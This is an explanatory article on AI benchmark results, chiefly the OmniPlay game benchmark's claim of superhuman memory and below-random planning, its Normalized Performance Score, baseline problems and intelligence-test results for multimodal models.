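# Superhuman memory and below-random reasoning in multimodal AI models, and what uneven abilities mean for measuring general intelligence

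## What the claim says and the terms it uses

A multimodal model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that takes in more than one kind of input, such as text and images. Omni-modal models also take in sound and video. According to *Mind with Eyes* (2025), these extra inputs make reasoning tasks more complex because the model has to process sight and sound together and combine them correctly. Researchers test such models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and often compare the scores with people's.

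In *OmniPlay* (August 2025), Bie, Huang and colleagues tested six omni-modal models on five computer games and found an unusually wide spread in their abilities. They concluded that the models show "superhuman performance on high-fidelity memory tasks" but fail systematically at tasks that need robust reasoning and strategic planning. On the hardest memory task, the best model scored 399 on a scale where human experts score 100. On a strategy game, several models scored worse than an agent that picks its moves at random.

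The finding matters because people tend to infer general ability from a single number or a single striking feat. That inference has some basis in humans, whose working memory and reasoning tend to go together, but it may have much less in AI systems. Suppose a system scored 400 on memory and −50 on planning. Its average would be 175, well above human level, even though it planned worse than random choice. A capability profile instead lists a system's score for each ability. Researchers call a profile uneven, or "jagged", when the scores differ widely relative to people.

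An average can also understate how often users run into a model's weaknesses. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2026) compares a model's competence to a bridge with equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans. The mean span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends a fifth of the distance on short spans and four fifths on long ones, so the span underfoot averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. The long spans represent stretches of tasks where the model is unreliable, and a user whose tasks fall anywhere along the bridge meets them more often than the mean suggests. This is a stylised argument, not a measurement, and it concerns neighbouring tasks within one tool more than broad abilities like memory and planning.

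### Baselines and the Normalized Performance Score

"Superhuman" and "below random" both depend on a comparison. A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same task, and the choice of group can change the baseline considerably. For OmniPlay, Bie and colleagues recruited twelve people with more than 500 hours of gaming each and let them practise first, but did not select them for skill at memorising sequences. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. It also recommends testing people and systems under the same conditions, with the same instructions, response format and tools.

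The random baseline is the score of an agent that picks uniformly among the permitted answers or actions. On a multiple-choice test with four options, it is 25%. In a game, researchers have to measure it by having the random agent play, because random moves sometimes succeed by luck.

Bie and colleagues combine the two baselines in their Normalized Performance Score (NPS):

NPS = 100 × (model − random) / (human − random)

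Random play therefore scores 0 and the human baseline scores 100. For example, suppose random play earns 10 points in a hypothetical game and human experts earn 50. A model that earns 70 points scores 100 × (70 − 10) / (50 − 10) = 150, which is superhuman. A model that earns 4 points scores 100 × (4 − 10) / (50 − 10) = −15, which is below random.

A score on this scale is the model's lead over random play as a percentage of the experts' lead, which can be small. If the experts scored only 14 points on a harder version of the same game while random play stayed at 10, a model with 30 points would score 500. A score of 399 therefore means that the model's lead over random play was about four times the experts' lead, not that its memory was four times as large.

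A model that ignored its input and guessed evenly would score near zero, so a score clearly below zero must have another cause. The model may make a systematic error, such as always choosing the tempting wrong option. It may also produce output that the game cannot accept, or do nothing while random play earns some points by chance. None of these is quite the same as being less able than a random guesser. A score of −2 with a standard error of 5 points is indistinguishable from random play.

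Other scales would show below-random performance less clearly. *AI GameStore* (2026), another game benchmark, sets the median human score to 100 in each game and limits model scores to a range from 1 to 10,000 before averaging. Burnell and colleagues propose reporting the percentage of people a system outperforms. Neither scale has a fixed point for chance performance, so a finding of "worse than random" depends partly on the choice of scale.

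### The things called memory

In this literature, "memory" refers to at least four different things, and a system can be strong in one while almost entirely lacking another. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts tests of human cognition to AI and scores GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, on each. The table paraphrases some of the paper's test questions and sorts them by the kind of memory they test.

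| Kind of memory | Where the information sits | A question that calls on it | GPT-5's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge in the parameters | In the numbers that training fixed inside the model | What happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete? | 9 of 10 |
| Context memory | In the model's current input | How long is the battery warranty in this document? | 3 of 3, under reading comprehension |
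| Working memory | In use, while the model operates on it | Add 40 to the list 10, 20, 30, then reverse the list. | 4 of 10 |
| Long-term memory storage | Somewhere that outlasts the current input | What was the main conflict in last weekend's film? | 0 of 10 |

These categories are less clearly separated than a table suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues count questions about a long video as working memory, although the video is still in the input when the question arrives. GPT-5 got full marks for working memory with text but lost points on images, sound and combinations of the two, which may have as much to do with perception as with memory. The researchers also score retrieval separately, meaning how fluently and accurately a system accesses what it has stored. GPT-5 earned 4 of the 10 points for retrieval, and none of the 4 reserved for avoiding invented facts.

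Of these terms, writers most often confuse context memory and working memory. A model's context window is the input it can take in at one time. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) compares it to a computer's main memory and cites the AI company Anthropic for describing it as "working memory". Psychologists use that term more narrowly, to mean holding information briefly while operating on it. Burnell and colleagues list working memory under the executive functions, the abilities that direct thought and action towards a goal, because it draws on attention and sometimes reasoning as well as memory.

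*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) shows that the distinction is real. Gong tested 15 language models on the N-back task, in which letters arrive one by one and the subject reports whether each matches the letter N places earlier. People do worse as N grows because they must hold more letters in mind. The models also did worse, even though every earlier letter remained in their input and they could consult any of them. Their median sensitivity, a statistic that is zero at chance, fell from 2.57 when N was 1 to 0.52 when N was 6.

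The errors clustered on lures, letters that repeat the current one at a nearby but wrong distance. When the task was to match the letter two back, the models accepted a median 79% of lures one place off as matches, compared with 4% of other non-matching letters. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations could tell matches from lures almost perfectly, so the models had the information but made little use of it in their decisions. When Gong partly erased the identity of the competing letters, sensitivity rose in 42 of 43 cases, while focusing the models' attention more sharply on the right position hardly helped. These were fairly small models, of 14 billion parameters at most, and they answered without working through intermediate steps. The numbers will not carry over to the strongest current systems, but the logical distinction between having an item in the input and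 using it correctly under interference still applies.

Hangman is a more familiar example. The host thinks of a secret word and answers guesses about its letters. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a chat model is the host. The model may settle on a word in its hidden reasoning, but standard chat interfaces discard that reasoning between turns. On the next turn, the model has an exact transcript of every guess but no longer has the word, so it has to make up one that fits the transcript.

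The researchers split a conversation into branches to expose the improvisation. In one branch they asked for the secret word, and in the others they asked whether the secret was some other word that fitted the same clues. A consistent host would confirm one word and deny the rest. They also proved that a model with only the public transcript cannot guarantee consistency while two or more words still fit it. The model's replies have the same probabilities whichever of those words it "chose", but the rules will at some point require different replies for different words. So the host has perfect context memory but no private place to keep a decision from one turn to the next.

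The missing storage can sit outside the model. The software around a model in a test, called the harness, controls what the model sees, what it may keep and how its actions are carried out. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) surveys systems that write notes or database entries during one task and bring the relevant ones back into the input later. Whether such a system has long-term memory storage depends on whether the notes count as part of it. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, but concede that this resembles calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator.

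Distinguishing between these kinds of memory helps explain why benchmark results differ on whether AI memory is good. OmniPlay's memory game asks a model to reproduce a sequence of icons and sounds, which mostly tests perception and context memory. Bie and colleagues attribute the superhuman score to architecture, because people can hold only about seven items in mind and the model has no such limit. They therefore do not take the score as evidence of superior general reasoning. In *AI GameStore*, by contrast, memory is among the models' weakest abilities. The model receives recent screenshots and actions plus a scratchpad, and it loses any older information it didn't write down.

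Some tests openly measure several abilities together. *OmniMemBench* (2026), a test of long-term memory for text, images, audio and video, warns that its scores combine retention, retrieval and reasoning. Psychologists would call this a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named for.

### Reasoning and planning

OmniPlay's conclusion mentions reasoning and planning together, but they are different abilities. Reasoning means inferring a rule, a relation or a conclusion from what is given. Planning means choosing a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. For example, a traveler who misses a few trains reasons when she works out that the line doesn't run on Sundays, and plans when she then arranges three connections to arrive by Monday noon. A good plan usually needs some reasoning, but a person can understand every rule of chess and still plan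 badly.

Fluid reasoning, which means solving unfamiliar problems that cannot be answered from stored knowledge, is especially important in arguments about general intelligence. It is hard to test in a model trained on much of the internet, because a problem that looks new to the examiner may have appeared in the training data.

Researchers classify planning and reasoning in different ways. Burnell and colleagues place planning among the executive functions and list reasoning separately. Hendrycks and colleagues treat planning as part of "on-the-spot reasoning", where it is worth 1 point of 10 and induction, the discovery of an underlying rule, is worth 4. GPT-5 received the planning point and half of the induction points. A total score for "reasoning" can therefore change even when planning ability does not. OmniPlay tests reasoning with a game about discovering which colour plays which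 note, and planning with a game about commanding a squad. The low scores in the two games may have different causes.

### Three versions of the claim

The claim that "models have superhuman memory and below-random reasoning" can mean three things, each of which needs different evidence. Here, M is a model's memory score and R is its score on a reasoning or planning task, both expressed as NPS.

- **Different models show the two extremes.** Some model has M above 100, and some model, possibly another one, has R below 0.
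- **One model shows both.** A single model has M above 100 and R below 0.
- **All models share the same uneven shape.** In every model M is well above R, whether or not either score is extreme.

If one model shows both extremes, the different-models version is also true, but the reverse does not hold. The shared-shape version is independent of both. For example, if every model scored 60 on memory and 30 on planning, the models would share a shape but show neither extreme.

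The argument against trusting a single score is strongest if one model shows both extremes, because only then does its total hide both a superhuman ability and a worse-than-chance one. Finding the extremes in different models is compatible with a much more ordinary pattern, in which strong models do fairly well at everything and weak models do badly at everything. Statisticians would describe that pattern with a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the shared variation in scores on many tests. If models instead share the same uneven pattern of strengths and weaknesses, that would suggest something common in how developers build or train them, but showing this requires scores from many models on many tasks.

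OmniPlay's scores show superhuman memory and failures at planning in different models, though its wording, in which "they" are superhuman at memory and "they" fail at planning, suggests that the same models do both. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, scored above 100 on memory, and it did well in the strategy game. The models that scored below zero in that game were open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and their memory scores were close to those of random play.

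## The game benchmark behind the claim

Most older multimodal benchmarks used questions about a fixed picture or clip, and most interactive ones left out sound. In OmniPlay, a model acts, receives new images, sounds and text in response, and acts again. Bie and colleagues spread the useful information over several senses so that a player relying on only one would struggle.

| Game | What the player does | Inputs | Intended challenge |
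|---|---|---|---|
| Whispered Pathfinding | Walks through a 3D maze to a hidden target | Images, speech, text | Combining sight and sound |
| Myriad Echoes | Watches icons light up, each with its own sound, and reproduces the order | Video, images, sound, text | Turning perception into symbols and then actions |
| The Alchemist's Melody | Finds out which colour plays which note and plays a scale | Images, sound, text | Abstract reasoning |
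| Phantom Soldiers in the Fog | Commands a squad on a partly hidden map | Video, speech, text | Planning under uncertainty |
| Blasting Showdown | Tries to outlast three opponents in an arena full of bombs | Images, sound, text | Reacting to several opponents |

Myriad Echoes is the memory game behind the superhuman score, although its designers did not list memory as its main challenge.

The rule-discovery game, The Alchemist's Melody, shuffles the links between colours and notes every round. The player hears a note after each click and must climb the scale from a given starting note without skipping any notes. One wrong click sends the player back to the start of the sequence. To do well, the player must work out the links and keep track of those already found.

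The strategy game, Phantom Soldiers, allows one command per turn, such as sending a scout to a point on the map. Some objectives stay hidden until a soldier discovers them, and scouts are twice as likely as other soldiers to discover them. Soldiers also stop somewhat short of or past the place the player chose. A voice offers tactical guidance throughout.

### Models, players and runs

The six models fall into two widely separated groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from Google, were leading commercial systems at the time. The other four are small open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Qwen-2.5-Omni, MiniCPM-o-2.6, Baichuan-Omni-1.5 and VITA-1.5. Bie and colleagues left out OpenAI's GPT-4o because its interface did not accept all the kinds of input at once.

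The test plan called for 50 episodes per difficulty level in the maze and memory games, 50 in the rule-discovery game and 30 per level in the strategy game. Humans and models all faced the same fixed set of scenarios. The models had written instructions but no training on the games. After practice rounds, each human played ten recorded episodes per level.

Unlike the other games, Blasting Showdown had only AI players. Gemini 2.5 Pro won 13 of its 36 matches, or 36%, and Bie and colleagues count this modest rate as further evidence of weak strategic planning. But four equally good players would each win at most a quarter of their matches, however well they planned. Without a human or random player for comparison, the tournament can only rank the models against each other. Even that ranking needs care, because MiniCPM-o-2.6 won six matches without eliminating anyone, by dodging bombs while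 its opponents destroyed one another.

### Which models hold the extremes

Three of the other four games have three levels each, and the fourth, rule discovery, has one, for a total of ten tasks. The table shows the published raw scores converted to NPS and rounded to whole numbers, with the models' names shortened. The navigation rows use step counts.

| Task | Gemini Pro | Gemini Flash | Qwen | MiniCPM | Baichuan | VITA |
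|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, easy | 98 | 96 | 67 | 87 | 88 | 79 |
| Navigation, medium | 99 | 96 | 79 | 91 | 93 | 84 |
| Navigation, hard | 95 | 95 | 76 | 82 | 85 | 83 |
| Memory, easy | 114 | −8 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −6 |
| Memory, medium | 157 | −2 | −2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Memory, hard | 399 | 81 | −2 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Rule discovery | 28 | 11 | 9 | 8 | 10 | −9 |
| Strategy, easy | 89 | 86 | −26 | −28 | 17 | −38 |
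| Strategy, medium | 74 | 6 | −9 | −42 | −35 | −69 |
| Strategy, hard | 88 | 55 | 11 | −21 | 8 | −49 |

All three scores above 100 belong to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came first on all ten tasks and never fell below random play. It scored between 73.6 and 88.6 on the strategy game. Its weak point was rule discovery, where it scored 28.4 and completed 20% of rounds, while people completed all of them.

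Four models, all open-weight, scored below zero on the strategy game, and they scored between −6 and 2 on the memory game. No model combined superhuman memory with below-random reasoning or planning, so OmniPlay supports the claim only if it means that some models have superhuman memory while others reason or plan worse than random.

Gemini 2.5 Flash shows the reverse pattern at the easy level, scoring −8 on memory and 86 on strategy. The model got that memory score because it consistently left out the first item, so the score is a poor measure of how much it could retain.

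Only one score for reasoning in the narrow sense was below zero, VITA-1.5's −9 on rule discovery. The rest of the "below random" finding concerns planning. Bie and colleagues use the more careful phrase "sub-par reasoning" in their results heading. That phrase is fair for the best model, whose score of 28 is far below the human baseline but above chance.

Small open-weight models still played unfamiliar games poorly a year later. In *PlaySuite*, Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2026) ran fourteen open-weight models of 2 to 30 billion parameters, including Qwen-2.5-Omni, on 5,734 games by independent developers. The models made meaningful progress in only a minority of the games. They often misjudged where things were on the screen, chose the wrong controls or failed to adjust when an action did nothing. The researchers left out commercial models, so their results cannot show how far the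 gap between open-weight and commercial models has closed.

Training on games can remove part of the weakness. *Game2Player* (2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter model that trained on a large collection of gameplay and reached 53.1% progress on GameWorld, a benchmark that shares no games with the collection. That was more than 20 percentage points above the same model before this training, and better than the commercial models Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. On a second benchmark, PlayerBench, it scored 31.2%, against about 60% for the strongest commercial models. OmniPlay's negative scores are therefore best read as results for four models available in mid-2025, not as a limit on what a model of that size can do.

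### Rebuilding the memory score of 399

Myriad Echoes has two phases. In the first, the model receives video frames and sound of 6, 10 or 15 icons lighting up in turn, and writes out the order as a list of positions and a list of icon names. In the second, it sees the grid of icons and clicks them in the same order.

The raw score gives half its weight to correct clicks, a quarter to correct positions in the written list and a quarter to correct icon names. On the hard level, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.2 correct clicks, 13.5 correct positions and 13.5 correct names out of 15. The human players averaged 2.6, 2.3 and 4.6, and the random agent 0.1, 0.07 and 0.03. These are the weighted sums:

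- **Gemini 2.5 Pro:** 0.5 × 10.2 + 0.25 × 13.5 + 0.25 × 13.5 = 11.85
- **Human players:** 0.5 × 2.6 + 0.25 × 2.3 + 0.25 × 4.6 = 3.025
- **Random agent:** 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.07 + 0.25 × 0.03 = 0.075

The NPS is then 100 × (11.85 − 0.075) / (3.025 − 0.075) = 100 × 11.775 / 2.95 = 399.2, which matches the published figure. Repeating the calculation for all three levels shows why the number is so large.

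| | Easy (6 icons) | Medium (10 icons) | Hard (15 icons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raw score | 4.2 | 3.1 | 3.025 |
| Human share of the maximum | 70% | 31% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro raw score | 4.75 | 4.825 | 11.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro share of the maximum | 79% | 48% | 79% |
| Sequences Gemini 2.5 Pro completed | 70% | 10% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro NPS | 114.1 | 157.0 | 399.2 |

Gemini earned 79% of the available points on both the easy and the hard level, yet its NPS rose from 114 to 399, almost entirely because human scores fell from 70% of the maximum to 20%. If people had still earned 70% on the hard level, they would have averaged 10.5 points and Gemini's NPS would have been 113. The "four times human" figure therefore depends on the low human score. Gemini's steady performance is still a real achievement, because the task grew from 6 items to 15 and the human players did not maintain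 their scores.

At the medium level, Gemini completed only one sequence in ten but still scored 157, because the human players did worse. A user who needed a ten-item sequence reproduced without mistakes would not call that superhuman in any useful sense. The model also did much better with 15 icons than with 10, which is odd because a simple memory limit would make the longer sequence harder.

#### What the model could look back at

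The comparison has a more serious problem than its denominator. In the clicking phase, the model's prompt includes the written sequence, which Bie and colleagues describe as the ground-truth sequence, meaning the correct answer. The human players evidently had no such list. Anyone reading from one would get far more than 2.6 of 15 clicks right, and the researchers attribute the low human scores to the limits of human memory, which makes sense only if the players had to remember the sequence.

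Half of the model's score measures how well it follows a written list. When Bie and colleagues took away the text, Gemini still transcribed all 15 items on the hard level but averaged only one correct click. Giving the model a written sequence that human players don't get departs from the equal conditions that Burnell and colleagues recommend.

The headline result still holds without the clicking phase. On the written lists alone, Gemini averaged 13.5, people 3.45 and the random agent 0.05, which gives an NPS of about 396. Here too the model had an advantage, because the video frames stayed in its input while it wrote its answer, whereas people had to recall the sequence. The result is good evidence that Gemini could perceive a long audiovisual sequence and transcribe it from its context, but weak evidence that it could retain information after the source was gone.

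The human scores may not measure memory capacity alone. The players averaged fewer than three correct clicks on the hard level, well short of the seven or so items people can usually hold in mind. They also named twice as many icons correctly as positions. The speed of the display, the strict order and the need to report rows and columns may each have lowered their scores.

### Navigation scores near 100

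The maze game produced the highest scores for most of the models. Bie and colleagues base the navigation score on the inverse of the average number of steps, since fewer steps mean better play. On the hard mazes, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 36.2 steps, people 13.9 and the random agent 482.7. These averages exclude the highest and lowest counts.

If "inverse" means one divided by the number of steps, the score is:

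100 × (1/36.2 − 1/482.7) / (1/13.9 − 1/482.7) = 36.6

The published score is 95.2. The plain step counts reproduce it:

100 × (482.7 − 36.2) / (482.7 − 13.9) = 95.2

Perhaps the researchers used "inverse" loosely, to mean that a lower count earns a higher score. The meaning matters because taking reciprocals of the raw scores keeps the ends of the NPS scale at 0 and 100 but changes every value in between. Multiplying every raw score by a constant, or adding a constant to each, leaves the NPS unchanged because the constants cancel.

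| Player, hard mazes | Average steps | NPS from step counts | NPS from reciprocals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human players | 13.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.2 | 95.2 | 36.6 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 84.7 | 84.9 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-Omni | 128.2 | 75.6 | 8.2 |
| Random agent | 482.7 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini took 2.6 times as many steps as people did, and Qwen-2.5-Omni took more than nine times as many. Both look fairly close to human level on the step-count scale because the random agent took hundreds of steps, which stretched the scale. Scores based on step counts measure how much of the random agent's waste a model avoids, while scores based on the reciprocals of step counts measure how efficient it is compared with a person. Neither is the single correct measure, but a score of 95 on the step-count scale doesn't mean a model is nearly as good as an expert.

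The game also requires less exploration than you might expect of a maze. Each turn, the model reads its position, its orientation, the distance and direction to the target and the distance to the walls, and a voice may announce that the exit is 4.7 metres straight ahead. Small models could do reasonably well by turning towards the target and avoiding walls, which may be why they scored far better in the maze than at strategy.

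### The human players and the random agent

An NPS is only as reliable as its two baselines. The 7 August 2025 version of the OmniPlay paper describes five human players, all men aged 22 to 28. The 29 September revision describes six men and six women, of whom eight were young adults and four were between 35 and 50.

The headline scores are the same in both versions. The human averages published with the five-player description give exactly the 399.2 reported with the twelve-player description, and they reproduce the revised scores of all six models on the hard strategy game. Adding seven people would almost certainly have changed at least some of these averages. The scores most likely still come from the original five players, though a coincidence or an error in the description is possible. Readers can't tell from the two versions whose performance counts as 100.

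Uncertainty about the group matters most where the human lead over random play is small. In the earlier version, Bie and colleagues report that players' averages typically varied by less than 8% of the mean. An 8% higher human score on the hard memory game would lower Gemini's NPS to 369, and an 8% lower one would raise it to 435. Both scores would still be superhuman relative to the people tested. Testing a group chosen for skill at memorising sequences could change the NPS much more.

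*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks evaluators to state how many people took part in the human baseline, what qualified them and how the evaluators recruited them. It also warns that small samples make baselines noisy, a frequent problem in machine learning. OmniPlay provides most of the requested details, but gives two conflicting versions of them.

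The random agent raises a similar question. The test plan calls for 50 episodes per maze level, but its published results fit five. On the easy mazes, the agent averaged 193.2 steps, with a minimum of 25 and a maximum of 500. Five episodes would total 966 steps. Without the highest and lowest counts, the average would be (966 − 25 − 500) / 3 = 147.0, exactly the published figure. With 50 episodes, this average would be about 190. The results for the medium and hard levels also fit five episodes.

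The random baseline hardly matters for navigation, because random play did so much worse than everything else. In the strategy game, the baseline determines whether a model scores above or below zero. Random play earned 27.6 points out of 100 on easy, 40.4 on medium and 31.9 on hard, so it did best on medium, which was supposed to be harder than easy. If it had earned 27.6 on medium too, Qwen-2.5-Omni would have scored 11 there instead of −9. VITA-1.5 and MiniCPM-o-2.6 would still have scored well below zero.

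The size of a negative NPS can mislead. VITA-1.5 earned no points at any level of the strategy game, but its NPS ranged from −38 to −69 because the random agent's score changed from level to level.

The published error margins offer little help in judging such differences. Bie and colleagues give VITA-1.5 a score of −49.2 on the hard strategy game, with a standard error of 6.0. That score corresponds to an average of zero points. Since no run can earn less than zero, every run must have earned zero, and the standard error should be zero too. Gemini's margin of 3.6 on the hard memory game looks too small. Gemini clicked all 15 icons correctly in 60% of runs and averaged 10.2 overall, so its other runs averaged only 3. With results that far apart, the clicking phase alone would produce a standard error of about 14 points over 50 runs. Gemini's score would still be far above 100, but the smaller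 gaps between models are less certain than the margins suggest.

### How Bie and colleagues explain the results

The researchers attribute the memory score to Gemini 2.5 Pro's architecture, which they say lets the model turn a fast stream of sights and sounds into an exact list of symbols and then consult it. They caution that this is not a sign of superior general reasoning, but the abstract omits that caveat and mentions superhuman memory directly beside failures of reasoning.

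The account fits the hard level, where Gemini transcribed 90% of the items, but is less convincing on the medium level, where it got fewer than six out of ten positions right. It also does not explain why the four open-weight models, which have access to their input too, transcribed almost nothing. Evidently, a model must not only have the sequence in its input but also perceive it correctly and produce an answer in the required form.

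Bie and colleagues argue that the root cause of the failures is poor fusion, meaning that the models combine information from different senses badly. They base this on experiments in which removing one input sometimes improved performance and contradictory inputs often ruined it. They conclude that making models larger may not be enough for robust intelligence and that researchers should work directly on fusion and on resolving conflicts between senses.

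Fusion problems may well be common in these models, but that is far from showing that they are a root cause. The experiments that removed or contradicted an input used the maze and memory games, while nearly all the clearly negative scores came from the strategy game. A model could also fail at strategy because it plans badly, misunderstands the rules or gives commands in the wrong format, and the total score does not separate these causes. In rule discovery, a player can hear every note correctly and still lose track of which colours it has tried.

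Results from six models do not fully support the remark about size. The models differ in developer, training data and design as well as in scale, so OmniPlay cannot isolate the effect of scale. One commercial model scored higher than the other five on every normalised task, including the planning tasks on which the small models did worst.

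## Results on intelligence tests made for people

OmniPlay's human baseline comes from at most twelve people. Intelligence test publishers have scores from large population samples, so a psychologist can convert a raw score into a percentile, the percentage of people of the same age who score lower. Researchers have given such tests to AI models and built new benchmarks based on the abilities the tests measure.

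### The Wechsler test for adults

The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale is a battery of short subtests that a psychologist gives to one person at a time. *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues, 2024) reports how ten models, six of which could process images, scored on parts of the fourth edition. Developers have long since replaced all ten, so the scores don't describe current models, but the study remains the clearest case of high memory and low reasoning scores in the same model.

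The Wechsler scale combines subtest scores into index scores, which have a population average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

| Index | Subtest | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Digit Span | Repeats digits forwards, backwards or in ascending order |
| Working memory | Letter-Number Sequencing | Sorts a mixed string, numbers first and then letters |
| Working memory | Arithmetic | Solves word problems without pen and paper |
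| Perceptual reasoning | Matrix Reasoning | Chooses the picture that completes a pattern |
| Perceptual reasoning | Visual Puzzles | Chooses the pieces that fit together into a given shape |
| Perceptual reasoning | Figure Weights | Chooses the shapes that balance a scale |
| Perceptual reasoning | Picture Completion | Names what is missing from a picture |

Nine of the ten models scored at or above the 99.5th percentile on working memory. The tenth, Gemini Nano, a small model for phones and similar devices, scored at the 37th. Only the six multimodal models could take the perceptual reasoning subtests, and they did very badly.

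| Model | Working memory (percentile) | Perceptual reasoning (percentile) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 150 (above 99.9) | 50 (below 0.1) | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 150 (above 99.9) | 58 (0.3) | 92 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 139 (99.5) | 50 (below 0.1) | 89 |
| Gemini Goldfish 1.5 | 145 (99.9) | 52 (below 0.1) | 93 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 150 (above 99.9) | 50 (below 0.1) | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 (99.9) | 81 (10) | 64 |

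Every multimodal model that took the test scored near the top of the human range on one index and well below average on the other. Gaps this wide occur in about 0.1% of the people whose scores set the test's norms. In OmniPlay, by contrast, the extreme scores came from different models.

However, a model can rank in the bottom percentile and still do better than random guessing. For example, if a test has 25 puzzles with five options each, guessing earns 5 points on average. If 99% of people earn more than 8 points, a model that earns 8 does better than guessing but ranks in the bottom percentile. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues report no chance baseline, so we can't tell from their scores whether any model did worse than random guessing.

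#### How the researchers turned the test into prompts

The researchers copied the manual's instructions and examples into prompts, and two trained clinical psychologists scored the answers against the norms for people aged 25 to 29. The researchers left out the processing speed subtests because they saw no way to give them faithfully to a model, so they could not calculate an overall IQ. They also left out a subtest that involves moving physical blocks. The prompts kept some wording meant to be read aloud, and a few models responded to the instruction to listen by explaining that they could not hear.

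A person taking Digit Span hears the digits once and has to remember them. The models received the digits as text that stayed in their input while they answered, so repeating them forwards was closer to copying than to remembering. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues concede that this access to the full context gave the models an advantage on some subtests.

Gemini Nano repeated nine digits forwards, as all the other models did, but only three backwards, which put it at the 2nd percentile. It could not sort any of the strings of letters and numbers. All the information was still in its input, so it lacked the ability to manipulate that information. The larger models could reverse the digits and sort the strings, so their high scores do reflect some working memory as psychologists define it, though the models did not have to retain the information.

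The test also stops too early to show that a model's memory is superhuman. Its longest forward sequence is nine digits, which 17.5% of people aged 25 to 29 can repeat. The models reached high percentiles by making almost no mistakes across the subtests.

#### What the low scores measure

"Perceptual reasoning" combines seeing with reasoning, and the subtests differ in how much they require of each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored at the 50th percentile on Figure Weights, which presents small algebra problems as pictures, and at the 25th on Matrix Reasoning. It scored at the 0.4th percentile on Visual Puzzles, which requires mentally turning shapes and fitting them together. Its perceptual reasoning index of 81 therefore combines average quantitative reasoning with very poor spatial reasoning. It also scored at the 0.1st percentile on Picture Completion, which does not count towards that index.

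The same models reasoned well in words. On Similarities, which asks what two things have in common, the six multimodal models ranked between the 84th and 95th percentiles. So the Wechsler results are good evidence that 2024 models could not reason from pictures, but they do not show that the models were unable to reason in general.

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues suggest that closing the gap may require separate, specialised architecture for vision. Their results give some reason to doubt this. Between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Matrix Reasoning scores rose from the 0.1st to the 25th percentile and Figure Weights scores from the 0.1st to the 50th, although Visual Puzzles and Picture Completion scores hardly changed.

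### Visual reasoning in later models

Two years later, the same lead researchers wrote a harder battery of 428 questions for *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026). They did not repeat the Wechsler test on newer models because the earlier ones had already reached its ceiling on memory and its floor on perception. The new battery's memory sequences have up to 1,600 items, and a model has to pick the right sequence from four similar ones.

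Researchers tested six generations of Google's Gemini models, up to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and six OpenAI models, up to GPT-5.4. After adjusting for each question's difficulty, they found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's odds of answering correctly were more than 50 times those of Gemini 1.5 Flash. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If the older model had a 10% chance of answering a question correctly, its odds were 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 50 gives 50 to 9, or a chance of about 85%.

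The gains were uneven. One set of algebra problems came in two versions, with the balance scales either drawn or described in words, and the models approached mastery of the verbal version much sooner. They improved more slowly at noticing what was missing from a picture. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues attribute the unevenness to an architectural bias towards language, but acknowledge that the models may also have had too little visual training data. The battery has no human norms, so its scores can track progress between models but can't show how the models compare with people.

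*VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) compares recent models with people on 1,391 puzzles of the kind found in IQ tests. Some use abstract shapes and others use realistic images. Three leading models of 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged between 41.3% and 70.9% on the abstract puzzles. Seventeen older or smaller models averaged 26.8%. The best score on the realistic puzzles was 78.2%, and all the models scored below people.

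The researchers also tried to separate seeing from reasoning. For 209 of the realistic puzzles, they had models describe the picture as if to someone who could not see it, and then solve the puzzle. Even when the description was correct, the strongest models answered wrongly about 9% to 12% of the time. This subset excludes rotation and three-dimensional puzzles, which are hard to put into words and may be where perception causes the most trouble.

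These scores are percentages of correct answers, not percentiles, so they cannot be placed on the Wechsler scale. But a model that solves 70.9% of abstract puzzles has moved beyond the near-total failure that most models showed on Matrix Reasoning in 2024. Weak visual reasoning persists, but its extent now varies widely among leading models.

### Memory and reasoning in sound

Listening tests offer a useful comparison because they involve no pictures. *RAIL* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 32 tasks to test 26 models that accept audio. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. The theory groups narrow abilities, such as remembering a sequence, under broad ones, such as memory.

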